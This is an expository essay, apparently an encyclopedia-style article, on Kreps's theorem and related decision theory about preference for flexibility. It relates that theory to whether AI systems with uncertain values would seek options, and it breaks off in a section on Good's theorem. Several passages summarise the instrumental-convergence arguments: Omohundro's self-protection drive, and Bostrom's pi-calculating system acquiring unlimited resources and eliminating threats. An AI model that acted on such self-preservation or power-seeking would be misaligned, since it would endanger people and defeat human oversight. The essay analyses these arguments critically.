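# Preference for flexibility and option-seeking AI

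## What does it mean to prefer one set of options to another?

In the economic theory of choice, an agent has a preference for flexibility if it ranks every set of options at least as high as any smaller set inside it, and sometimes ranks two sets combined strictly above each of them alone. The economist David Kreps (1979) proved the standard theorem about this preference in *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, showing that such an agent behaves as if it were uncertain about its own future tastes.

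Several researchers who worry about advanced AI have argued that a capable AI system would try to keep its options open whatever its goal. Kreps's work suggests that an agent might also do this without having one settled goal, because it does not know what it will want or because it wants several things at once.

### A restaurant now, a meal later

Kreps's example is a person who first picks a restaurant and later picks a meal there. The first choice is between menus, where a menu is any set of options from which the agent will later choose one. The second is between the items on the chosen menu. Many decisions work this way. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique (2022), in *A Mathematical Theory of Classifiers; Representations and Applications*, mention saving, which determines what a person can afford later, and careers, which can determine where a person can live.

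A set of options is a menu only if the agent itself will choose exactly one item from it. Under other interpretations, the same set may rank differently. In their survey *Ranking Sets of Objects*, Barberà, Bossert and Pattanaik (2001) compare the set {x, y} with {x} and with {y}, where y is less attractive than x, and find six defensible answers. If a random device picks the item, {x, y} ranks between {x} and {y}, because the agent might get either one. If the agent gets both items, as when two new members join a committee, the ranking depends on whether each is welcome.

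A utility function gives each item a number, with higher numbers for items the agent likes better. Suppose a diner named Alice gives steak a 10, fish a 6 and salad a 3. When the outcome depends on chance, her expected utility is the sum of each outcome's number multiplied by its probability. If a steakhouse runs out of steak on half of all Fridays and serves everyone salad instead, a Friday dinner there has an expected utility for Alice of half of 10 plus half of 3, or 6.5.

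Alice is unsure about the kitchen, but she knows what she likes. An agent with uncertain values does not yet know which ranking of outcomes it will have, or should have, when it chooses. For example, someone may not know on Monday whether they will crave steak or fish on Friday, or may still be deciding whether eating meat is wrong.

An agent with plural values holds several standards of evaluation, whether or not it is uncertain about any of them. A tenant comparing two flats may know the rents and commute times exactly, care about both, and have no fixed rate for trading one against the other. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) describes such cases as competing utility functions, and holds that they influence choice in most real situations. When one function puts x above y and the other puts y above x, the two items can be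 incomparable. This differs from a tie, which a five-pound cut in one flat's rent would break. After such a cut, the tenant may still be unable to rank the flats.

### The agent that knows its own ranking

In the simplest case, the agent has one ranking of items and knows on Monday that it will still have the same ranking on Friday. The ranking is complete, meaning that for any two items the agent either prefers one or counts them as equally good. It is also transitive, meaning that if x is at least as good as y, and y is at least as good as z, then x is at least as good as z.

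For this agent a menu is worth exactly as much as its best item. Writing u for the utility function and V for the value of a menu A,

V(A) = the largest u(a) among the items a in A.

Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique illustrate the rule with a shopper who wants one particular camera, a Canon 5D Mark III. For this shopper, all shops that stock it are equally good, whatever else they sell. Alice's three dishes make seven possible menus, but the rule gives them only three values. The four menus that include steak are worth 10, the two with fish but no steak are worth 6, and the menu with only salad is worth 3. Adding fish to a menu with steak, or removing it, doesn't change the menu's value to her, so she has no reason to enlarge or shrink such a menu.

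Kreps's condition 1.1 is that the ranking of menus comes from one fixed ranking of items, with each menu judged by its best item. Under this condition, if menu A is at least as good as menu B, then the best item in A is at least as good as anything in B. Adding B's items to A cannot produce a better best item, so A is exactly as good as A and B combined. His condition 1.2 is that this equality holds whenever A is at least as good as B. Kreps proved that the two conditions are equivalent for any complete and transitive ranking of menus.

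The argument above covers the step from 1.1 to 1.2. The step back is short too, for a finite number of items:

1. Read a ranking of items off the one-item menus, so that steak ranks above fish if {steak} ranks above {fish}.
2. Take any menu and let a be its top item on that ranking. For another item b, {a} is at least as good as {b}, so by condition 1.2 {a} is exactly as good as {a, b}.
3. Since {a, b} ties with {a}, it is also at least as good as {c} for a third item c. By condition 1.2 again, {a, b} ties with {a, b, c}.
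4. Carry on until no items remain. The full menu ties with {a}, which means that its best item alone fixes its place.

The equivalence is useful because it turns a claim about an agent's mind into one about its choices. An observer can look for two menus whose union the agent ranks strictly above both. A single ranking of items can account for all the agent's choices of menu if and only if no such pair exists.

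However, a strict preference for a combined menu is evidence of uncertain values only if the items on it are sure to be available. Barberà and colleagues point out that a person may want {x, y} rather than {x} because x might no longer be available when the time comes. The unreliable steakhouse from earlier is worth 6.5 to Alice, and a fish restaurant that never runs out is worth 6. A restaurant that offers both dishes, with the same unreliable supply of steak, gives her steak half the time and fish the other half, for an expected utility of 8. She therefore prefers the combined menu to either restaurant's alone, even though her tastes haven't changed. An AI system acting in a messy environment may well not have a guarantee that its options will remain available.

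### Leaving doors open

The idea that flexibility could be worth something in itself, beyond the value of the best option now in view, goes back to the economist Tjalling Koopmans's *On Flexibility of Future Preference*, a 1962 discussion paper published in a book in 1964. In *Study week on the econometric approach to development planning*, the proceedings of a meeting at the Pontifical Academy of Sciences, Koopmans described the paper's aim as expressing a present preference for flexibility in future preferences. In the discussion at that meeting, he imagined a planner who would give up some satisfaction now to "leave open more doors" for later. The planner might build machinery that can make many kinds of goods, even though more specialised machinery would be cheaper if the future mix of production were certain. Koopmans thought the idea mattered in practice for long-range planning, but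 he found it hard to formalise and admitted that his own attempt had not gone very far.

"Worth something in itself" can mean two things here, and they describe different agents. Koopmans's planner gives something up to keep options open because the planner's own ranking of outcomes may change. Each option is valuable because of what the planner might later want from it. Someone else might value the number of options as such. Barberà and colleagues report a theorem by Prasanta Pattanaik and Yongsheng Xu that shows what this second attitude can imply. Suppose that all one-item menus offer equal freedom, that adding a second item to a one-item menu always adds freedom, and that adding the same new item to two menus never changes their order. Then, for finite menus, the only transitive ranking that fits is by the number of items.

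Amartya Sen objected that counting options ignores what people want. He argued that someone who wants to walk home is not equally free when allowed only to walk and when allowed only to hop on one leg, although each set contains one option. Barberà and colleagues cite a reason to value choice that doesn't depend on what the person wants, which is John Stuart Mill's view that choosing develops a person's faculties. But the counting rule is of little help with the question about AI, because a machine that maximised the number of its open options would have that number as its single fixed objective. Koopmans's idea that options matter because the agent's values are unsettled is more interesting here.

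### Free options, paid options and other people's options

The usual argument that AI systems will seek options starts from a settled goal. *The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argued that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design would show certain "drives", including self-protection and the acquisition of resources. These drives are tendencies that will be present unless something explicitly counteracts them. *The Superintelligent Will* (Bostrom, 2012) named the general claim "instrumental convergence". This is the thesis that certain means, such as survival and resources, serve a wide range of final goals, so many intelligent agents are likely to pursue them. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (Tarsney, 2025) lists keeping one's options open among the proposed means.

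The agents in this argument look a lot like Alice. Tarsney models an agent with a fixed utility function moving through a tree of decisions. The agent values each branch by the best prospect it can reach from there, which is the best-item rule. Only the observer is uncertain about which utility function the agent has, and formal results on power-seeking start from the same kind of uncertainty about goals. Kreps's agent, by contrast, behaves as if it were uncertain about its own tastes.

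The phrase "option-seeking" can also run together three claims of very different strength.

The weakest claim is that an agent will not refuse options that have no downside. This is true of Alice even if she has no preference for flexibility, since fish on the menu does her no harm. We can predict little about her behavior from it, because she would be just as content without the fish. Bostrom notes a parallel for information: in standard models its value is never negative, and it is zero if the information could never change a decision. Even so, an agent could accumulate many harmless options. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. If acquiring more resources had no downside, it could go on doing so indefinitely, to keep checking that it had made 32.

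A stronger claim is that an agent will give something up to keep or gain options, which is what option-seeking means in the strict sense. If Alice already has steak on her menu, she will give up nothing to add fish. If she has only fish, she will give up as much as 4 units of utility to add steak, but she would give up just as much to replace the fish with steak, so having both dishes is worth nothing extra to her. Koopmans's planner, by contrast, will give something up to have both options. The same tradeoff limits agents of the kind Bostrom describes, because an agent that can't easily acquire resources or put them to use may often find that more of them are not worth the investment.

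The alarming claim is that an agent will take control from others. Bostrom argues that a superintelligent system built only to calculate digits of pi would, in many situations, have reason to acquire unlimited physical resources and, if possible, to eliminate potential threats to itself. This requires more than a preference for large menus. Other people must also have something the agent could use, or stand in its way, and the agent must gain more than it loses by taking from them. These conditions don't follow from how the agent ranks menus. A diner who likes a long menu has no conflict with other diners unless the food runs short. Tarsney likewise treats the danger to humanity from a power-seeking AI as a further premise, which doesn't follow from the usefulness of power.

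Uncertainty about values can also give a machine reason to protect a person's options rather than its own. *Constructive Alignment* (2026), a proposal for AI systems that help people over long periods, starts with a machine that is unsure what its user wants. It recommends that, as the machine becomes less confident, it should increasingly favour actions that preserve or expand the user's capacity to shape their own future.

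A single known ranking mostly settles how an agent treats options. The agent accepts free options indifferently, gives something up only to get better items or to insure against losing them, and takes from others when its goal and circumstances make that worthwhile. An agent with uncertain or plural values has no such ranking to consult when it chooses between sets of options. Can its uncertainty or its plural values lead it to accept options, give something up for them or take them from others, without a single fixed objective behind the behaviour? The answer depends partly on what counts as a fixed objective, because an agent that weighs its possible future tastes against one another needs a rule for the weighing, and that rule may itself be a fixed objective.

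## What did Kreps prove about agents unsure of their future tastes?

An agent that doesn't know what it will want later needs some way to compare menus that suit different future tastes. Kreps started with a complete and transitive ranking of menus and placed two conditions on it, without assuming how the agent makes these comparisons. He proved that an agent whose ranking meets both conditions ranks menus as if it had a list of possible future tastes, found the best item on the menu for each taste, and added up the values of those items.

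### The two axioms

Write A ≽ B when the agent finds menu A at least as good as menu B, A ~ B when it finds them equally good, and A ∪ B for the menu that combines them. The monotonicity axiom is that a larger menu is never worse:

if A contains every item in B, then A ≽ B.

This excludes, for example, a dieter who would pay to keep cake off the menu.

The other axiom, which Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique call ordinal submodularity, is about additions that gain nothing:

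if A ~ A ∪ B, then A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C for every menu C.

Suppose a restaurant serves good roast chicken, and a diner gains nothing when it adds dry roast chicken. Under submodularity, adding the dry chicken still gains her nothing if the menu also has steak, soup or anything else. If she can't imagine ever picking the dry chicken over the good one, adding other dishes won't change that.

However, the axiom also excludes some diners who seem sensible. One example is a diner who will crave either steak or chicken, doesn't know which, and cares only about being certain to get what she craves. Adding steak to a menu with only salad doesn't help her, since she might still crave chicken, but adding it to a menu with salad and chicken helps her a lot, because the menu then covers both cravings. Her ranking of menus satisfies monotonicity but not submodularity.

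Alice knows her ranking and judges each menu by its best item, so she satisfies both axioms. Kreps's theorem covers her as the case with only one possible taste.

### The theorem

Let Z be a finite set of items. Kreps's Theorem 1 is that a complete and transitive ranking of the menus made from Z satisfies both axioms exactly when there is a finite set S, and a number U(z, s) for each item z and each s in S, such that the ranking orders menus by

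v(A) = Σₛ max U(z, s),

where the maximum is over the items z in A and the sum is over all s in S. Each s is a subjective state, one of the possible future tastes that the formula attributes to the agent.

Kreps's own example is a diner who will want steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1. Getting the dish she wants is worth 1 to her, and getting the other is worth 0. A menu with only steak therefore has an expected value of 0.9, and a menu with only chicken has an expected value of 0.1. A menu with both is worth 1, because she can choose whichever dish she turns out to want. The combined menu is worth more than either single-dish menu, which can't happen under a rule that values a menu by its best item.

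Any ranking of this form satisfies the axioms. Adding items to a menu can't lower the best score in any state, so monotonicity holds. If adding B to A leaves the total unchanged, then B didn't raise the best score in any state, because no other state's best score could have fallen to offset the rise. So in every state, A already has something at least as good as everything in B. This is still true after C is added to the menu, so submodularity holds.

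### Building the states out of the ranking

The harder direction starts with nothing but a ranking of menus and has to produce the states. Kreps's route goes through a relation of domination between menus:

1. Say that A dominates B if A ~ A ∪ B, so that an agent who has A gains nothing from B.
2. If A dominates both B and C, it dominates them together. Since A ~ A ∪ B, submodularity gives A ∪ C ~ A ∪ B ∪ C. Since A ~ A ∪ C as well, A ~ A ∪ B ∪ C.
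3. Each menu A therefore has a largest set that it dominates. Call this set f(A). It contains A and everything that is superfluous once A is available, and A ~ f(A).
4. Create one state for each set F that is the largest dominated set of some menu, leaving out the full set Z. In that state, every item inside F is worth 0, and every item outside F is worth the same positive amount, w(F). A menu scores w(F) if it has at least one item outside F, and 0 if it lies wholly inside.
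5. The full set Z scores w(F) in every state. Any other menu falls short of Z's total by the sum of w(F) over all the sets F that contain it. Work down the ranking from the top, choosing the amounts so that menus that tie have equal shortfalls and lower-ranked menus have larger ones.

A and f(A) tie, so they should get the same total. They do, because any F that contains A also contains everything A makes superfluous. Step 5 can also always be completed. When one of these sets strictly contains another, it ranks strictly higher. If they tied, the smaller set would dominate the larger one, so the smaller set couldn't be the largest set that anything dominates. By the time we reach a set F, we have therefore already chosen the amounts for all the sets that strictly contain it, and we can still make w(F) as large as necessary.

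For Kreps's diner, neither {steak} nor {chicken} dominates the other, so each is its own largest dominated set, and there are two states. In the state for {steak}, steak is worth 0 and chicken is worth something, so she craves chicken. In the state for {chicken}, she craves steak. A steak-only menu falls short of the full menu by w({steak}), and a chicken-only menu by w({chicken}). Since she ranks the steakhouse higher, w({chicken}) must be larger. Setting w({chicken}) to 0.9 and w({steak}) to 0.1 reproduces the numbers in the example, but 0.6 and 0.4, or 3 and 2, would produce the same ranking.

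### How much the ranking leaves open

Kreps derived the states in this proof entirely from the agent's ranking, without needing to know what the agent thinks about. The theorem shows that the agent chooses as if it had these possible tastes, though its actual thoughts could be quite different. As Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini (2001) recount in *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space*, Kreps later reinterpreted his result as a model of unforeseen contingencies, in which the agent knows that its own list of what might happen is incomplete. Such a diner can't name any circumstance that would make her want chicken, but she keeps it on the menu because something might. Dekel and his coauthors took no position on whether she really foresees her possible tastes or only behaves as though she did.

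An agent in Kreps's theorem can seek options without a fixed ranking of final outcomes, but it still has a fixed objective when it chooses a menu. Kreps's diner has no single ranking of dishes. However, Kreps assumed that she has a complete and transitive ranking of menus, which the function v represents, so she acts as a maximiser of v when she chooses a restaurant. The theorem doesn't cover an agent that can't compare some of its menus.

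Even when an agent satisfies the axioms, the list of tastes isn't unique. Dekel and colleagues give the example of an agent who prefers longer menus to shorter ones. With three dishes, each half of the following table gives a list of tastes that accounts for this ranking.

| Possible taste | Steak | Chicken | Fish |
|---|---|---|---|
| A favourite and a tie: steak night | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| A favourite and a tie: chicken night | 1 | 2 | 1 |
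| A favourite and a tie: fish night | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| A strict order: steak night | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| A strict order: chicken night | 1 | 2 | 0 |
| A strict order: fish night | 0 | 1 | 2 |

With the tastes in the top half, a menu with one dish is worth 4, a menu with two is worth 5, and the full menu is worth 6. With those in the bottom half, the values are 3, 5 and 6. Both sets of tastes rank menus with more dishes higher, but they have no taste in common. The diner is always indifferent between two of the dishes in the top half, but never in the bottom half. All six tastes together also produce the same ranking. Hamze Bajgiran and Echenique derive the smallest number of states that can represent a given ranking, which for this one is three. So an observer could say that the agent behaves as if it had at least three possible tastes, but not which three.

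The sum in Kreps's formula isn't evidence of how the agent combines its tastes either. Suppose a diner has the three tastes in the top half of the table, but multiplies her best score on a steak night by her best score on a chicken night and then adds her best score on a fish night. One-dish menus come to 3, steak with chicken to 5, the other two pairs to 4, and the full menu to 6. Dekel and colleagues found another list of tastes whose best scores add up to 7, 10, 9 and 11 for the same menus. The order is identical, so we can't tell from her choices of menu whether she adds or multiplies. Kreps had already shown that if a ranking comes from any rule that strictly increases with the best score in each state, adding up the best scores over some other set of states gives the same ranking.

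Preferences over menus don't reveal probabilities either, even if we somehow knew which tastes were possible. In the example, steak is worth 0.9 in the steak state because a desire of size 1 is multiplied by a probability of 0.9. A desire of size 1.8 with probability 0.5 would also give 0.9, and a desire for chicken of size 0.2 with probability 0.5 would still give 0.1. So a diner who expects to want steak on most nights ranks all menus the same way as one who expects to want it on half of all nights, but much more intensely than she ever wants chicken. This matters for prediction because the second diner will order chicken five times as often.

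### Menus as prizes and lotteries as dishes

These gaps arise partly because Kreps used only a ranking of menus, which shows that the diner prefers the full menu to the steakhouse, but not by how much. *Preference for Flexibility in a Savage Framework* (Nehring, 1999) added bets. The statistician Leonard Savage had shown in 1954 how to derive a person's probabilities from their preferences over acts, which are bets that assign an outcome to each way the world might turn out. In Nehring's version, the outcomes are menus, so an act might give the diner the steakhouse if it rains and the chicken restaurant if it doesn't.

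Bets like this measure the differences in value between menus. On Kreps's numbers, going from chicken only to steak only is a gain of 0.8, and going to the full menu is a gain of 0.9. So the diner should be indifferent between the steakhouse for certain and a bet that gives her the full menu with probability 8/9 and the chicken restaurant otherwise. If her amounts were really 0.6 and 0.4, she would be indifferent at a probability of 1/3. She would rank the three menus the same way in both cases but accept different bets.

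Nehring's main result characterises agents who maximise the expected value of the best item they will later choose. The extra axiom, which he calls indirect stochastic dominance, expresses a preference for more opportunities in expectation. His technique also yields a simple proof of Kreps's theorem. As Dekel and colleagues describe his approach, he considers only tastes with two levels of satisfaction, like those in steps 4 and 5 of the proof. Under that restriction his representation is unique, but it typically uses more states than necessary. According to Sadowski (2013), in *Contingent preference for flexibility*, Nehring's bets still can't separate tastes from beliefs. For example, an observer who learns that the chicken state contributes 0.1 can't tell whether the agent is unlikely to crave chicken or would crave it only mildly.

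Dekel and colleagues let menus include lotteries as well as ordinary dishes. For example, a diner can choose a coin flip between chicken and fish, and the flip then determines what she eats. They also assume that, whichever of her possible future tastes she turns out to have, she will rank lotteries by expected utility.

This is enough to tell apart the two halves of the table. Suppose a menu has steak and a coin flip between chicken and fish, and we add a coin flip between steak and chicken. The new flip is useless to the diner with a favourite and a tie, because on every kind of night something else on the menu is at least as good. Her total is 5 before and after. For the diner with a strict order, the total rises from 4.5 to 5, because on a chicken night steak and the old flip are each worth 1 to her and the new flip is worth 1.5. A diner who pays for the new flip therefore can't be the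 one with a favourite and a tie.

The general proof uses the same kind of test. Because expected-utility tastes have straight indifference lines, we can construct two menus that are equally good under every taste on a list except one. That taste belongs on the list exactly when the agent prefers one menu to the other in some such pair. When the list is finite, it is unique. It is also the shortest list that could account for the ranking, provided the agent always counts a higher score under any taste as an improvement.

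The assumptions behind the uniqueness result are mild. The agent must rank menus consistently and continuously, must not be indifferent among all of them, and must gain nothing from being allowed to randomise between the items on a menu. A stronger condition, independence, gives a sum across states like the one in Kreps's formula. It requires that mixing two menus in the same proportion with a third doesn't change their order. Unlike in Kreps's setting, additivity restricts behaviour here, and a diner who multiplied her scores would violate it. Dekel, Lipman and colleagues later published a corrigendum because two of the original axioms were too weak for the results that relied on them. The corrigendum strengthens both axioms, and the characterisations then hold.

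The uniqueness depends on assuming that every future taste obeys expected utility. Dekel and colleagues acknowledge that someone with one known taste that violates expected utility can appear in their framework to have several possible tastes. The number of states would then reflect how the person evaluates lotteries, and the person might have no doubt about what they will want.

### A likely craving or a strong one?

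We can't recover the probabilities from lotteries either. The usual methods for eliciting someone's beliefs require that the prize be worth the same to them however the world turns out. If a person would rather win £10 on rain than on sun, we infer that they think rain is more likely. We can't make this inference when the uncertainty is about their own tastes, because the value of the prize then varies with the tastes they turn out to have.

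One solution, suggested by Dekel and colleagues, is to use money, because its value doesn't vary with the diner's tastes. Suppose she doesn't know which dish she will want but does know how she will value small sums. The menu offers chicken, or steak with a £1 voucher, and £1 is too little to change what she orders. She will collect the voucher on nights when she wants steak. If she expects to want steak nine nights in ten, the voucher is worth about 90p to her in advance. If she expects to want it half the time but with a very strong craving, the voucher is worth about 50p. The strength of her craving doesn't affect the voucher's value, so that value shows how probable she thinks it is that she will want steak.

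Sadowski's method needs no such yardstick. In his example, a retailer signs a supply contract today and orders stock tomorrow. By tomorrow, the retailer alone will know whether demand is high or low, but everyone will see an index of consumer confidence, so the contract can offer one menu of quantities when confidence is high and another when it is low.

Suppose high and low confidence are equally likely, and a small improvement to the large-order option is useful only if demand turns out to be high. Suppose also that the retailer is indifferent between getting this improvement when confidence is high and getting one three times as large when confidence is low. The benefit under high demand is the same kind of benefit in both cases, so its intensity cancels out, and high demand must be three times as likely when confidence is high. If a similar trade shows that low demand is only a third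 as likely when confidence is high, the chance of high demand must be 3/4 under high confidence and 1/4 under low confidence.

Sadowski proves that, if the probabilities of the public signal are known, this works exactly when the signal is informative enough. Formally, the agent must hold as many linearly independent sets of beliefs across signals as there are possible tastes. If the retailer thought consumer confidence was unrelated to demand, the comparison would reveal nothing.

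Sadowski acknowledges a further limitation. His model assumes that the signal changes how likely each taste is but not how intense it is. He proves that any ranking of contracts that fits a model in which intensities change with the signal also fits his. The beliefs he recovers are therefore unique within his model, but the choices he infers them from can't confirm that the model is right.

Ahn and Sarver (2013), in *Preference for Flexibility and Random Choice*, took a more direct approach by combining a ranking of menus with the frequencies of later choices from each menu. If the diner orders steak on 90 percent of the nights when both dishes are available, then the steak state has probability 0.9. The ranking of menus then determines how much each craving matters. With both kinds of data, the probabilities and the relative sizes of the utilities are unique.

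This requires that the diner predict herself correctly, which Ahn and Sarver express as two conditions. First, if adding an item makes a menu strictly better, she must sometimes choose that item. Second, if she sometimes chooses an item for a reason other than breaking a tie, adding it must make the menu strictly better. A diner who meets only the first condition has overlooked some of her future tastes. She sees no point in having chicken on the menu and then orders it. A diner who violates the first condition wants chicken on the menu but never orders it, which Ahn and Sarver interpret as a sign that she values freedom of choice for its own sake.

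Ahn and Sarver's method is more persuasive than the others because it uses people's actual choices and doesn't assume that money or anything else keeps a constant value. But it requires the observer to see many choices from the same menu while the agent's view of that menu stays the same. Ahn and Sarver note that someone who had overlooked a taste should learn about it the first time it appears, and might then rank the menus differently.

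### Other agents with the same ranking

All these methods assume that the agent has uncertain tastes and weighs them by probability, but a ranking of menus doesn't establish this. In *Subjective ambiguity and preference for flexibility*, Gorno and Natenzon (2018) dropped submodularity and kept only monotonicity. They proved that any numerical values that represent a monotonic ranking are also the values an extremely pessimistic agent could assign. This agent is unsure of its future tastes, attaches no probabilities to them, and judges each menu by the best item it could get under the worst possible taste.

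For finite menus, a simple construction shows why. Let v be any assignment of values to menus in which adding items never lowers a menu's value. For each menu B, define a state in which every item in B is worth v(B) and every other item is worth as much as the full menu. A menu's score in a state is the value of its best item there, so in the state for B, a menu A scores v(B) if B contains all of A, and the full menu's value otherwise. Since no menu containing A is worth less than A, A's lowest score is v(A), which it gets in its own state.

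For Kreps's diner, the construction gives one state where steak is worth 0.9 and chicken is worth 1, another where steak is worth 1 and chicken is worth 0.1, and a third where both are worth 1, which doesn't affect the worst cases. A steak-only menu is worth 0.9 at worst, a chicken-only menu is worth 0.1 at worst, and the full menu is always worth 1. These are the same three numbers as before, but this diner has no idea how likely any of her tastes are. The earlier diner who wanted to be certain of satisfying her craving is also a pessimist of this kind, and the construction works for her even though she violates submodularity.

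The agent may also be certain of its tastes, as Alice was when she wanted fish on the menu in case the steak ran out. Barberà and Grodal study agents of this general type in *Preference for Flexibility and the Opportunities of Choice*. These agents have one utility function over the items but are uncertain about the process that leads from the menu to the final choice.

Uncertainty about facts can have the same effect. *A Theory of Subjective Learning* (Dillenberger, Lleras and colleagues, 2014) models an agent who expects to receive information before choosing, while an observer can't see the information arrive. For example, a diner might want only to eat whichever dish the kitchen has cooked well tonight. She thinks it will be steak with probability 0.9 and chicken with probability 0.1, and a friend will tell her which once she has sat down. A menu with only steak is worth 0.9 to her, a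 menu with only chicken is worth 0.1, and a menu with both is worth 1. These are exactly the values Kreps's diner assigns, even though this diner has one fixed goal.

The agent also doesn't have to be uncertain about anything. Nehring points out in *Preference for Flexibility and Freedom of Choice in a Savage Framework*, an earlier version of his paper, that a ranking of menus that no single known taste can explain may come from an intrinsic preference for freedom of choice. For example, the ranking of the agent who prefers longer menus fits someone with either set of tastes in the table, and it equally fits someone who follows the counting rule that Pattanaik and Xu derived from axioms about freedom.

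When an agent pays to have both steak and chicken on the menu, an observer can infer that at least one of four things is true: the agent is unsure which dish it will prefer, it thinks a dish might run out, it expects to learn more before ordering, or it values choice for its own sake. The agent's later orders help narrow down the explanation. A diner who always prefers steak and only worries that it will run out will never order chicken when steak is available, and someone who values freedom as such may never order chicken at all.

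But later choices don't separate Kreps's diner from the diner whose friend knows the kitchen, because both order steak on nine nights out of ten. To tell them apart, the observer has to offer options whose outcomes depend on the facts, as Dillenberger and colleagues do by studying menus of acts. If a restaurant offered only "whichever dish came out well tonight", the diner with the informed friend would need nothing else on the menu, while Kreps's diner would still want to choose for herself. Without a test like this, an agent with one settled goal and incomplete information can be mistaken for an agent that doesn't know what it will want.

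## When is an extra option worth paying for?

Kreps's diner values a steakhouse at 0.9 and a restaurant that serves both steak and chicken at 1, so keeping chicken available is worth 0.1 to her. It might be worth nothing to another diner with the same doubts about her tastes, because the option's value also depends on what she will find out before she orders.

To calculate a price, we need more than Kreps's ranking of menus. Suppose we know the probability p(s) of each possible taste s, and how much the agent would like each item a if it had that taste, written u(a, s). Suppose also that prices are in the same units as u. An agent that learns its taste before choosing can pick the best item for that taste, so a menu A is worth the expected maximum:

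v(A) = Σₛ p(s) max u(a, s).

An agent that has to choose now can do no better than the item with the highest average, which gives it the maximum expectation. The value of flexibility is the difference between the two:

F(A) = Σₛ p(s) max u(a, s) − max Σₛ p(s) u(a, s),

where both maxima are over the items a in A. For Kreps's diner with both dishes on the menu, this is 1 − 0.9 = 0.1.

The value of flexibility is never negative. Let a* be the best item to commit to now. An agent that waits can still take a* whatever it learns, so for every possible taste the best item on the menu is at least as good as a*. The same is therefore true on average across tastes. The value of flexibility is zero only if a* is best, or tied for best, under every taste with positive probability. Steak doesn't meet this condition because it is worth 1 less than chicken on a chicken night, which has a probability of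 0.1.

Chávez and Shachter (1995), in *Decision Flexibility*, call this average shortfall the brittleness of an action. They prove that the action with the highest expected utility is also the least brittle, since the expected maximum is the same for every action. The value of flexibility is therefore the brittleness of the agent's best commitment.

### What one more dish adds

Whether an option b is worth paying for depends on its marginal value, v(A ∪ {b}) − v(A). If A is the steakhouse menu and b is chicken, this is also 0.1. It equals the value of flexibility here because steak is both the only dish on the steakhouse menu and the dish she would commit to if she had to choose now. The value of flexibility is the gain from choosing later rather than now from the same menu, while the marginal value is the gain from adding b to the menu when the agent will choose later either way.

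Alice knows she likes steak best, so she would pay 4 units to add it to a menu with only fish. The value of flexibility is still zero for her, because she would lose nothing by ordering the steak now.

An extra option can also make flexibility less valuable. Suppose Kreps's diner finds a restaurant that also serves duck, which is worth 0.95 to her whatever she craves. Duck adds nothing to a menu with both steak and chicken, which is already worth 1. But it halves the value of flexibility, because she could now commit to duck and lose only 0.05 on average. In *A Measure of Decision Flexibility*, Shachter and Mandelbaum (1996) call a plan robust if it works well under many conditions, as choosing duck does, and adaptive if it leaves room to react to new information. If a restaurant with only duck is cheaper by more than 0.05, the diner should go there. An agent with uncertain values might likewise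 look for one outcome that is good under nearly all the values it might have, and then have little reason to collect options.

### Uncertainty without learning

Now suppose the restaurant takes orders on Monday for Friday's dinner. The diner is as uncertain as before, but she won't learn what she craves until after she has ordered. Steak gives her 0.9 on average and chicken gives her 0.1, so she orders steak. The full menu is worth 0.9, the same as a menu with only steak, so she would pay nothing to add chicken.

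The same is true of any agent that never learns its taste, however many tastes it thinks it might have. We can give each item its average utility,

ū(a) = Σₛ p(s) u(a, s),

and a menu is then worth as much as the item with the highest average. This is Alice's best-item rule, with ū in place of her known utility function. The agent's doubts may change which item comes out on top, but they can't make two items worth more together than the better one alone. A machine that divides its confidence between two moral theories, can measure both on a common scale, and expects no further evidence would act exactly like a machine with one settled goal.

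The diner can also learn what she craves too early. If she knows before she picks a restaurant, she can go to the steakhouse on steak nights and to the chicken restaurant on chicken nights. She gets 1 either way, so a restaurant with both dishes is no improvement. The second dish helps only if she learns what she craves after she picks a restaurant and before she orders.

What the diner learns must also be able to change her order. If she will learn how much she wants steak, but will always want it more than chicken, adding chicken to the menu has no value for her. For Kreps's diner, the menu's value depends on learning and variety as follows.

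| | Never learns her craving | Learns it before ordering |
|---|---|---|
| Steak only | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| Steak and chicken | 0.9 | 1 |

The extra dish and the extra knowledge are worth 0.1 together but nothing separately. Kreps's formula counts the best item in each state, so it values a menu as if the diner will learn the state before choosing. If an agent's ranking of menus fits the formula and the agent strictly prefers a combined menu to each of its parts, the agent acts as if it expects to learn something before it has to choose.

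### A hunch before ordering

Learning usually leaves some uncertainty. Suppose the diner gets a hunch as she sits down about what she will crave when the food arrives, and the hunch is right 95 percent of the time for either craving. Over 1,000 dinners, she should expect to crave steak on 900 nights and chicken on 100. Her hunch will correctly point to chicken on 95 nights and wrongly point to it on 45. Since a chicken hunch is right 95 times out of 140, she should follow it and order chicken. Following her hunches gets her the right dish on 950 nights, compared with 900 if she always orders steak. Keeping chicken on the menu is therefore worth 0.05 to her, half of what it was worth when she could be sure.

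If her hunch is right only 80 percent of the time, having chicken as an option is worth nothing. She would have a hunch for chicken on 80 chicken nights and 180 steak nights, so she should order steak even then. In general, if the hunch is right with probability q, the extra dish is worth q − 0.9 when q is above 0.9, and zero otherwise. An agent that is already fairly confident about its values will pay for options only if it expects evidence strong enough to overturn that confidence.

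Evidence and changes of plan usually cost something as well. In an example from Chávez and Shachter, a host plans a party for a day with a 0.7 chance of sun. A party outdoors is worth $100 in sun and nothing in rain, and a party indoors is worth $40 in sun and $50 in rain. The best commitment is to hold the party outdoors, which has an expected value of $70. The host can instead set up on the porch, pay $1 for a forecast that is right 90 percent of the time, and then pay $5 to move the tables outdoors or indoors. This plan is worth about $79 before costs and $73 after them, so it beats the commitment by about $3. If moving the tables cost $9, the host would do better to commit to an outdoor party from the start.

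These calculations require a list of what the agent might learn. Chávez and Shachter doubt that any plan can allow for possibilities the decision-maker has never considered. Shachter and Mandelbaum suggest increasing the uncertainty in a model to make up for what it leaves out, though they admit the assumptions behind this are hard to justify. An agent that followed their advice could give up more for flexibility than its evidence supports.

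### Good's theorem on free information

The inequality behind the value of flexibility also answers an older question about why we should prefer to decide on more evidence. Torsell (2024) recounts in *Janina Hosiasson and the Value of Evidence* how the philosopher A. J. Ayer posed it in 1957. In Ayer's example, a horse called Eclipse has one probability of winning given only that the champion jockey will ride it, and another given many other facts as well. If a probability is just a logical relation between a hypothesis and some evidence, both numbers are correct, so Ayer asked why we should bet using the second.

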